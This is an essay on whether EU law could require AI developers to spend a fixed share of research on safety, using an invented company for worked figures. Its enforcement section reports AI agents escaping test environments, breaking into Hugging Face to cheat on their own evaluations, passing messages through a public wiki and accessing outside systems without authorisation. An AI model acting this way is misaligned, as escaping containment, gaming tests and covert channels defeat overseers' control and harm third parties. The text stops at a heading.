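# Legal basis and proportionality of an EU safety research obligation for AI developers

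## What a safety share is and which legal questions it raises

A safety share is the minimum fraction of research resources that an AI developer must by law devote to safety research. The resources can be staff time, computing power or money. Safety research includes keeping a model's behaviour in line with its developers' intentions, testing models for dangerous abilities, and studying how they work internally. Since 2023, scientists, forecasters and one large developer have put forward figures between 5% and a third. No EU law sets such a minimum, and it is an open question whether the European Union could adopt one.

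The companies that a safety share would bind already fall under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, amended in July 2026. The Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The provider of such a model is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Stricter duties apply if the model carries systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

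### The ratio and its units

Write R for all the resources a provider puts into research in a year, and S for the part that goes to qualifying research, the research that counts towards the safety share. Then

s = S / R

and a law with a floor f requires s to be at least f. The division is easy. Deciding what goes into S and R, and in what unit, is most of the work.

The size of a safety share depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. Provider P, an invented company, spends 10 billion euros a year on research, with 1 billion going to staff and 9 billion to computing, and has a turnover of 20 billion. Safety work receives 12% of the staff spending and 2% of the computing spending.

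| P's research spending | Total (million euros) | Safety part | s | Shift needed for a 10% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | none |
| Computing | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 720 |
| Staff and computing together | 10,000 | 300 | 3% | 700 |

P already meets a 10% floor on staff, with a share of 12%, but its 2% share of computing is only a fifth of what the same floor would require. The money figure is the average of these two shares, weighted by each resource's share of the research budget (0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 2% = 3%), so for a company that spends nine-tenths of that budget on computing, it is always close to the computing figure.

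Even these numbers depend on prices. If P's safety staff earn a fifth less per hour than their colleagues, 12% of the pay covers nearly 15% of the hours. If the price of computing halves and P runs the same experiments, its money share rises from 3% to 3.8% even though it does no more safety work.

The denominator must also be defined carefully, because developers use their chips to serve customers as well as to do research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. The safety share is then 5% of all computing power, or 9% of the computing power used for research.

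### Where the idea comes from

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company dedicated 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power) to this problem over four years. The 20% applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured, so its share of the total would fall as the company added capacity. If a company's capacity doubles every year, a fifth of its starting capacity is 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two and 2.5% after three.

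The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published in Fortune, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never came near the 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to one source, nobody ever settled how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth. In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's allotment at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

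All these accounts concern the team, but OpenAI had pledged the 20% to the problem and expected many teams to contribute. A defender of the company could therefore try to count work done by its other teams. The reporting makes it very likely that OpenAI broke the promise on any natural reading, but the promise lacked an agreed S, a schedule and an outside check, all of which a law would need.

In May 2024, the month OpenAI disbanded the team, *Science* published a call by 25 researchers for a larger figure. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) ask major technology companies and public funders to allocate at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They argue that larger models and training runs alone will probably not solve the open safety problems, and they estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI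 publications concern safety. They give no calculation for the one-third figure.

Two features of the call matter for anyone who wants to turn it into law. First, Bengio and colleagues would count a broad range of research, including work on reducing bias, reliability in unfamiliar situations and society's defences against misuse, as well as the control of advanced systems. This makes a third of the budget a milder demand than it would be with a narrow list. Second, they address the figure to companies and funders as an appeal. When they turn to what regulators should make compulsory, they name whistleblower protection, incident reports, registration and access for outside auditors, but not the one-third share.

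Proposals for a compulsory share followed in 2026. The most detailed is AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an explicitly tentative proposal published in August by a group of forecasters. It would have the US government require companies to spend at least 25%, for example, of their compute on safety research and at least 70% on serving outside customers. That leaves 5% for making models more capable. As a share of research resources alone, s would be 25/30, or 83%, which is far more than Bengio and colleagues asked for, even though 25% looks lower than their figure. The proposal would start the safety floor at about 5% of compute and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

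Others would make the share depend on how capable models have become. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for devoting 25% of compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The percentage comes from nuclear plants, where by ptd's reading safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs. This analogy with another industry does not measure how much AI safety research needs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes incentives instead of a fixed share. Once automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, these would move resources out of risky research and into either safety or wider use of existing AI.

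Most of these ideas are American and are for US law. The European figure is 10%. It was a research target in a draft of the Code of Practice, but the drafters later dropped it. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

### What counts as qualifying research

Whatever the percentage, someone has to decide which work belongs in S. The AI Futures Project expects a regulator to find this very difficult, because the company knows much more than the regulator and because most research will mix safety with capability. One example of such mixed research is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings. OpenAI lists it among its techniques for aligning AI with human intent, and it also helped turn language models into products that people pay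 for.

The group's answer is to let a company use the compute set aside for safety however it likes, provided that it publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code. Capability research would then be a poor use of that compute, since the company would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group concedes that researchers might keep the company's production code out of their experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make their findings less relevant to the models that matter. Alternatively, outside auditors could check that the work is safety research and estimate how much it improves the company's models. In the EU, a duty to publish would also lead to a legal dispute over trade secrets, in addition to the one over money.

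The blurred boundary between safety and capability research matters in Gan's simulations, where a regulator fixes the shares before knowing how well safety research works. If safety research does nothing for capability, not knowing this raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main comparison, compared with an informed choice among the same rules. If safety research also makes models more capable, the increase can reach 5.9 points. The underlying risks are assumptions, so the size of these numbers means little outside the model, but their order is more informative. In the model, knowing whether safety research also improves capability is more valuable than knowing how productive it is.

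### The unit once AI systems do much of the research

Staff hours, once the obvious measure of research effort, are losing that role because developers now hand much of the research to their own models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's statement that its model Claude leads 26% of this work, meaning roughly that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while people supervise. The figure was under 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same release, and by August Claude was at least a collaborator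 in over 90% of the work.

A floor on the safety share of staff spending would reward Provider P for automating everything except safety research, and penalise it for using AI to do safety research faster. Suppose P replaces half of its other researchers with AI agents and leaves the safety team unchanged. Spending on those other researchers falls from 880 to 440 million euros, and the safety share of staff spending rises from 12% to 21% with no additional safety research. If P automates half of the safety team's work instead, the share drops to 6%, even if the agents do the work just as well.

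Measuring compute accounts for the work of agents, since every agent runs on chips, but it can understate safety effort. Anthropic cautioned, as 凤凰网 reported, that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, so a low share of compute does not prove a low effort. A provider under a high compute floor might have to invent compute-intensive experiments to meet it. It also matters whether the share is counted in chips or in computing capacity, since the oldest 20% of a company's chips provide much less than 20% of its capacity.

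Measuring the safety share in money would allow salaries and chips to be added together, and companies already keep financial accounts, but those accounts do not yet separate safety research from other research. Gan quotes Anthropic's registration statement for its stock-market listing, in which the company states that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan also notes that the company's estimate of a 6% safety share of research compute is based on best-effort labels for a single week. A law that measured the share in money would have to specify what price a provider charges itself for its own chips.

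### What a 10% floor would ask of provider P

If the floor is measured in money and set at 10% of all research spending, P must spend 1 billion euros on safety research. Its current safety spending, S, is 300 million. If the research budget stays fixed, the company must move f × R − S, or 700 million, from other research to safety. That is 7% of its spending on other research. The money could hardly come from salaries, because staff outside the safety team cost only 880 million in total, so most of it would have to come from computing.

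P may prefer to add new money rather than cut anything. Each added euro raises R as well as S, so the company needs to add (f × R − S) / (1 − f), which is 700 million divided by 0.9, or about 778 million euros. Moving existing money involves 3.5% of turnover, while adding new money costs 3.9%.

In Gan's model, extra safety compute comes from either capability research or customers, and the two routes affect different people. Taking it from capability research delays later models and the services they bring. In the baseline, each percentage point of compute taken this way postpones the end point of development by 0.11 months, or about three days. If the compute comes from customers instead, they get less service in the meantime, but development doesn't slow down. A law that fixed only s would let the provider choose between the two routes.

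It would also leave P two less welcome choices. P could reach 10% without spending more on safety by cutting its total research budget to 3 billion euros. Or it could relabel 700 million euros' worth of existing projects as safety research, which costs almost nothing and is the more likely response if S is loosely defined. Legislators could prevent the budget cut by requiring a minimum amount in addition to the ratio, but they could prevent the relabelling only with a definition that auditors can apply.

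### The layers of EU law

EU law is a hierarchy, and a rule that conflicts with a higher one is invalid. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), together called the Treaties, are agreements between the member states and rank highest. The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, has the same rank.

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which consists of national ministers, can amend the proposal, and both must normally agree before it becomes law. The AI Act is a regulation, a type of law that binds companies in every member state without national legislation.

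Parliament and Council can leave some matters to the Commission, which decides them through delegated or implementing acts. A delegated act, under Article 290 TFEU, supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. An implementing act, under Article 291 TFEU, sets uniform conditions for applying a law without adding to it. Parliament and Council must decide the essential elements, meaning the political choices in a law. Codes, such as the Code of Practice, rank below these acts, and companies can choose whether to sign them. The Court of Justice interprets all of these texts and can annul acts of the other institutions.

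A safety share could in principle be set at any level of EU law below the Treaties, and at each level a court would ask whether the institution had the power to act and whether the content respects fundamental rights. Under Article 5 TEU, the EU has only the powers that the Treaties give it, so every law needs a legal basis, which is a Treaty article that allows the EU to adopt it. A Commission act also needs an authorisation in a law. Among fundamental rights, a duty on how a company spends its research budget most clearly affects the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 of the Charter. Article 52 permits limits on that freedom if a law provides for them, they leave the essence of the right intact, and they are proportionate, meaning that they are suitable for their aim, no more restrictive than necessary, and not out of proportion to their benefit.

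A measure can have a valid legal basis and still be disproportionate. In 2006 the EU adopted a directive that made telecommunications companies store data about their customers' calls and internet use. Ireland challenged the directive's legal basis, which the Court upheld in 2009, noting that the case did not concern fundamental rights. Five years later, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court declared the same directive invalid because it interfered disproportionately with privacy and the protection of personal data.

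A safety share raises the question of whether any EU institution has the power to tell provider P how to divide its research budget, and if so, which one. It also raises a question of rights, which is whether 700 million euros a year is too much to require of P for the safety it buys. The unit used to measure the share affects both questions. A 10% floor on staff spending would cost P nothing, while a 10% floor on computing would redirect 720 million euros, so the choice between them looks much more like a political decision for Parliament and Council than a technical detail for the Commission. No new act would be needed, however, if the AI Act's existing duties on systemic risk already allowed the Commission to order a provider to do more safety research.

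## What the AI Act's systemic-risk provisions already require and allow the Commission to order

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to a safety share is Article 55, which obliges providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the dangers of those models. The Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A safety share could follow from the existing Act if the duty to reduce risk includes doing research, or if the Commission can order research after finding a model dangerous.

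### The models that Article 55 covers

Under Article 3(65), only general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities can pose systemic risk. The risk must affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Recital 110's examples include offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and control problems that arise when a model does not follow human intent. Much safety research is about these control problems. Recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

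Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a chip performs. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, this threshold is under review. A separate set of Commission answers explains that the Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as tested capabilities, number of users and access to tools. The threshold applies to each model separately, so a company that spread the same computing over twenty smaller models could stay below it. Provider P, the invented company with a 10-billion-euro research budget, has at least one model above the threshold.

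### What the article requires

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, part of a non-profit's online edition of the Act, gives the wording. The provider must

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use;
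- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Some of the work the Act requires would count towards a safety share. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is safety research on almost any definition, so the Act already makes providers spend something on it. Incident reports and physical security for data centres are further from research, although a generous definition might include work on protecting a model from theft.

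Recitals 114 and 115 describe how a provider would carry out these duties. They mention evaluations before release, outside testing where appropriate, risk-management policies, monitoring after release, protection against leaks, and suitable measures throughout the model's lifecycle. Neither mentions a research budget or a number of staff. Measure 8.2 of the Code of Practice deals with resources, but providers are free not to sign the Code.

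### Does a duty to mitigate risk include a duty to do research?

The case for reading research into Article 55 goes like this:

1. The provider must mitigate systemic risks and their sources, including risks that stem from development.
2. Loss of control over a very capable model is one of these risks.
3. Nobody yet has a reliable method of preventing it.
4. A provider cannot apply a method that does not exist, so it must look for one.
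5. Looking for one is safety research, so the Act already requires safety research.

The Act's wording supports the claims about the scope of the duty and about loss of control. The word "sources" also makes the duty more demanding than it looks. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. If a source is something a model can do or tends to do, mitigating it can mean changing the model itself, and filtering the model's answers may not be enough. It is also hard to dispute that reliable methods are missing. Bengio and colleagues argued that larger models and training runs would probably not solve the open safety problems, and in summer 2026 agents from two leading developers broke into other organisations'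 systems.

The weak point is the claim that a provider without a method for removing a risk must look for one. The provider can still reduce the risk by keeping the model off the internet, limiting who may use it, monitoring what it does, or deciding not to release it. All of these are mitigation, and none requires a discovery. Article 55 therefore lets the provider choose between research and restraint. The argument is stronger against a provider that insists on releasing a model widely, because it has ruled out restraint and only better methods can reduce the risk.

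The standard of effort is also uncertain. Point (a) refers to the state of the art, so a provider must keep up with the best available evaluation methods but need not invent better ones. Point (b) has no such phrase, so a strict reader could conclude that a provider must mitigate the risk whether or not a method exists. Recital 115 suggests a milder standard, since it provides for incidents that happen despite a provider's efforts to prevent them. Recital 109, which Pistillo quotes, adds that compliance should be "commensurate and proportionate to the type of model provider". On that reading, a very large company owes more effort than a small one, and for P this could plausibly include some research, though the recital gives no percentage.

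### A duty about models, with no fixed budget

Even if Article 55 requires some research, it ties the amount to the risk a model poses, whereas a safety share ties it to the size of a company's research budget. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose P spends another 5 billion euros designing its own chips. Its research budget rises to 15 billion and its safety share falls from 3% to 2%, but its models are as dangerous as before, so Article 55 requires no more of it. P could also reach 10% by funding theoretical work unrelated to the model it sells, and still infringe Article 55 by releasing that model without testing it.

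A second difficulty is that the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, so companies must be able to foresee what they can be fined for. Article 49 of the Charter requires the law to define offences and penalties in advance. The Court of Justice applies that principle to companies with some flexibility. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015) it upheld fines on a consultancy that had helped to run cartels without trading in the products. No EU court had ruled on such a case when the consultancy did this work, but the Court held that it should have expected the competition rules to apply, if necessary after taking legal advice.

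By the same reasoning, the Commission could probably fine a large provider that knowingly released a model with a serious flaw and made no attempt to find a remedy. A fine for spending only 3% on safety would be harder to justify, because no legal adviser could have worked out from Article 55 that P owes 10%, or how to count S and R.

### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act any AI system or model "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research (text from the law firm Hannes Snellman). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Under Recital 25, the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research and development (text from the Future of Life Institute).

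Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly. On this reading, the words "specifically" and "sole" exclude a general-purpose model that a company also sells. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, and the latter receives only the more limited protection that applies before release. The Act defines neither kind, so Pistillo borrows a similar distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product research serves to develop a product or production process and can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. For AI, this suggests testing both the scale of the work and its purpose.

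The borrowing has limits, as Pistillo concedes. The Large Hadron Collider is neither small nor product-oriented, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. Purpose is also hard to determine, because developers may use a general finding in next year's model.

Pistillo's examples of exempt scientific research are central to AI safety. One is research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it. Another is training models for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations take place inside a model. If Pistillo is right, some of the research that a safety share is meant to increase uses models that the Act does not cover at all.

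The argument from Article 55 still partly holds, because Article 2(6) exempts the research model and leaves P's commercial model covered. P could study deception in an exempt model and use the results to meet its duty for the model it sells. However, the exemption would make it hard for the Commission to use the Act to direct that research, audit it or set how much P does.

Article 2(8) is a bigger obstacle because it exempts activities as well as models. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, an official set of answers on the Act, confirms that research, development and prototyping before release are outside the rules. To reach 10% without new money, P would have to take 700 million euros from its other research, most of which probably concerns models not yet on the market. A duty to redirect that money would interfere with work that Parliament and the Council chose to exempt.

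On the other hand, Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from development, and much of this wording would be pointless if the obligations began only at release. The provisions can be reconciled if a provider that intends to sell a model in the EU must deal with the risks of developing it, while a provider that only experiments has no obligations. Other parts of the Act fit this reading. Recital 114 refers to evaluations before a model's first release, and according to the European Commission, providers must notify it when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models.

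Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Planning and small experiments before that run are therefore outside the lifecycle. Everything the provider later does to develop the model is part of it, before or after release. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and only the Court can settle the matter.

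This boundary works well enough for testing and fixing a particular model, but it is poorly suited to a safety share. For instance, research on how to detect deception in general may not be part of any commercial model's lifecycle. A rule that applies to each model from pre-training onwards would exclude this work and much of the other research that makes up R.

In the explanatory memorandum to its proposal for amending the Act, the European Commission promised to work "with priority" on more guidance about both exemptions, because companies had asked how the exemptions apply in practice.

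### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Developers now use such models for part of their research, and a requirement to spend a share of the research budget on safety would apply to that work too. The AI Act does not expressly require developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, whereas California's Senate Bill 53 does so for large developers.

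At first sight, the Act does not cover these models. It applies to AI systems once a company puts them into service, even for its own use, but to general-purpose models only once a provider places them on the market. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

Pistillo argues that recital 97 can bring a model used inside the company that built it under the Act. Under that recital, a provider that builds its own model into its own AI system, and puts the system into service, counts as having placed the model on the market. A system is a model plus the software and tools that let it act. A model that does research inside a company needs access to code, chips and data, so it will almost always be part of a system. Pistillo also argues that the exemption in Article 2(8) covers research on a model before anyone uses it, but not research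 that the model later carries out.

Recital 97 contains an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. P could hardly use it, because according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The July 2025 guidelines also list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, and the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines mentions internal processes that are essential for a product or affect people's rights in the EU.

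The argument is plausible, but its decisive step relies on a recital. Pistillo, discussing another part of the Act, cites the Court's rule that a recital cannot override an article, and a provider would make the same objection here. It is also unclear whether P's strongest model would be in service "in the Union" if P kept it on American servers and let only American staff use it. P might still come under the Act if it shared the research results with a European office, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

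If the Act covers these models, the AI Office can ask whether they are safe enough to do research, but it cannot require a given share of that research to be about safety.

### Questions and tests

In the same answers on enforcement, the European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice, with formal powers for when dialogue is not sufficient.

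The Commission's first formal power is to request information. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to ask for the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. P would probably have to answer a question about its safety share, because the number of people and chips working on a risk is evidence of how seriously P treats it. P would first have to decide what it counts as safety research, and an incorrect or misleading answer can lead to a fine. The Commission could thus learn the value of s for every large provider without having any power to set it.

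If the answers are insufficient, *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting the board of member-state representatives. The AI Office can also do this to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), its source code, the infrastructure that runs it and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could reveal what the testers are doing. These strong powers to examine one model provide the evidence that the Commission needs for an order.

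### What the Commission can order

The European Commission's *Article 93* lists the measures that the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine, so in practice it is an order. The Commission may request

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
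- restriction of the model's availability on the market, its withdrawal or its recall.

The reference to Articles 53 and 54 leaves out Article 55. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If P's paperwork is incomplete, the Commission can tell P to complete it. If P neglects its Article 55 duty to reduce systemic risk, the Commission can fine P, but it can order mitigation only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern. A recital reproduced in *Article 94*, an annotated text by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also links mitigation to a finding of risk, since it refers to risk mitigation for "identified systemic risks".

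The wording suggests that such an order could not require a fixed share of research resources, though no court has decided this. The evaluation concerns a particular model, so the mitigation has to address what the evaluators found in that model. If they find that P's agents break out of test environments, the Commission could require P to contain the agents better and to monitor them. It could probably also require P to investigate why they break out, because a fix is unlikely to last if nobody understands the cause. An order to spend 10% of all research resources on safety would be much harder to connect with the finding. The Commission would have to explain why 10% is necessary when 6% is not, and why research on P's other models should affect the amount.

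Article 93 also refers to implementing mitigation measures, which suggests measures that already exist. A company could spend 700 million euros on research that fails, and it would not have mitigated any risk.

Restricting market access is the more promising source of pressure. The Commission could keep P's model off the EU market until P has dealt with the risk, and let P decide how much research that takes. P will spend little if the solution is cheap, but if nobody knows how to solve the problem, it may spend far more than 10% or give up the European market.

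The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in an emergency by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show an infringement. A provider might contest this power because Article 93 does not mention it.

### What a provider can offer

The best route to a share under the current Act requires the provider's consent. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, Article 93(3) allows the Commission to make them binding by decision and to declare that it has no further grounds for action.

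Competition law has used this kind of bargain for years. *Alrosa* (2010) concerned De Beers' commitment to stop buying rough diamonds from a Russian producer. The Court of Justice held that companies which offer commitments knowingly accept that these may go beyond what the Commission could impose. The Commission only had to check that the commitments met its concerns and that the companies had not offered a less burdensome solution that would work equally well, while taking third parties' interests into account. If the Court treated Article 93(3) the same way, P could bind itself to a safety share that the Commission has no power to order.

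The offer would still have to address a systemic risk. A promise of "10% for safety" might not be enough, because it doesn't specify which risk the money would address. P could instead promise to spend an additional 400 million euros a year for two years on containing and monitoring its agents, with an outside auditor checking the accounts. If its total research budget stayed the same, the share spent on safety would rise from 3% to 7%. Unlike OpenAI's promise of 20%, this commitment would be binding.

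The Act is less clear about what happens if P breaks its commitment. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but P offered this measure itself. The implementing regulation partly fills this gap by letting the Commission reopen closed proceedings if a provider breaks a binding commitment. The Commission could then fine P for the infringement that the commitment was meant to settle, if it can prove that infringement.

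Commitments also bind only the company that makes them. A competitor in the same position could refuse, and the Commission would have to build a separate case against it. A provider that expects to lose the European market may offer extensive commitments under pressure, but the Commission can credibly threaten to exclude it only if it has found a serious risk.

### What non-compliance would cost provider P

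Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. P has a turnover of 20 billion euros, so its maximum fine is 600 million. A 10% safety share would require it to redirect 700 million a year. If the share were binding and P ignored it for three years, P would keep 2.1 billion in its preferred projects and risk up to 600 million in a single fine.

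This comparison slightly overstates the appeal of disobeying, because P would get safety research for its 700 million. If that research is worth more than a seventh as much as the work it displaces, the net cost of complying for one year is below 600 million and so less than the maximum fine. But P would also discount the fine by the chance of not having to pay it. If P expects a 50% chance of paying the maximum, complying is cheaper only if the research is worth more than four-sevenths as much as the work it displaces.

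The cap matters less for companies with higher turnover. If P had the same research budget but a turnover above 23.3 billion euros, its maximum fine would exceed 700 million euros. A young developer that spends heavily on research and earns little has the least to fear from a fine based on turnover.

Losing the EU market would cost P far more than a fine. If a quarter of P's turnover comes from the EU, complete withdrawal would cost it 5 billion euros in sales a year, and about six weeks of lost sales would equal the maximum fine. P would lose less in profit than in sales, since it could use the idle chips for other customers or for research. Even so, any provider with a large European business has more reason to fear withdrawal under Article 93 than a fine under Article 101. But withdrawal also hurts European customers, who may depend on the model, so the Commission would find it hard to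 justify as a response to a missed spending target.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission received its powers shortly after an incident that showed why it might need them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

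The team of 36 in Stan's headline is the unit that evaluates models. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30, nearly one for each member of the unit. With so few people, the unit would find it difficult to audit the research accounts of every large developer, even if the law provided for it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

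More incidents became public in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report. On 11 September researchers described an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a library of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* then reported that the Commission had confirmed OpenAI filed no formal incident report on this attack. Incident reporting is one of the most concrete duties in Article 55, but the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

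The Commission took a harder tone on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", as Cornelißen reports. He added that the Commission could require mitigation and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall models. The Commission had not yet said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received formal requests.

It did so in October. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty,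 said the questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but did not mention research budgets.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The answer will affect any later attempt to derive research duties from Article 55. If testing inside a company is exempt even when an agent escapes and attacks others, the Commission will find it very hard to claim authority over the company's research budget. Article 2(8) would help OpenAI in the case of the Hugging Face attack only if the two models were not yet on the market or in service, and Stan describes one of them as a flagship.

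No account published by early December 2026 reports a fine or an order under Article 93. A further procedural regulation was still in draft in November, but the title of the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* indicates that it concerns AI systems rather than general-purpose models.

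## The Code of Practice and its dropped 10% research target

The second draft of the Code of Practice included a 10% target for safety research, but the third draft dropped it. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) dates the second draft to 19 December 2024 and the third to 11 March 2025. Independent experts selected by the Commission wrote the Code, with comments from about 1,000 participants.

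Yoshua Bengio, one of the experts, had backed the call for a third of AI research budgets. He chaired the working group on technical ways of reducing risk. The far more modest 10% target, however, was in the part on risk assessment, which a group under Matthias Samwald handled.

### The two targets

Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), companies that signed would make broad commitments and carry out more specific measures under each. Key performance indicators (KPIs), most of them numerical, would track many of the measures. KPI 10.7.1 set a target for a company's own staff to spend 10% of its total research hours on "exploratory safety research". The drafters described all the KPIs as preliminary and did not explain their choice of 10% in their note on this part of the draft.

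The target would have cost a large developer fairly little. Suppose Provider P spends 1 billion euros a year on 2,000 equally paid researchers and 9 billion on computing. P would need 200 of those researchers on exploratory safety research, at 100 million euros a year. That is 1% of its total research budget, because the KPI did not count spending on computing.

The target was 0% for small and medium-sized firms and for providers that released only open-source models. A company of P's size could therefore have avoided the target by making all its models open-source, although nobody can recall a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

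A second indicator, KPI 10.4.1, concerned model elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do so that safety tests do not underestimate it. Testers might, for example, give the model extra tools or train it further on the task. For the highest risks, the engineering hours spent on elicitation were to reach 75% of those spent on the company's largest non-safety project, and for lower risks 33%.

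The 75% target was ambiguous. Under the measure it belonged to, companies would roughly match the elicitation effort (work on getting the best performance out of the model) in their leading non-safety projects, but the KPI could be read as covering all the engineering hours in such a project. If 20 of the 100 engineers on P's largest project work on elicitation, the target is 15 engineers on the first reading and 75 on the second.

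### Why the drafters removed them

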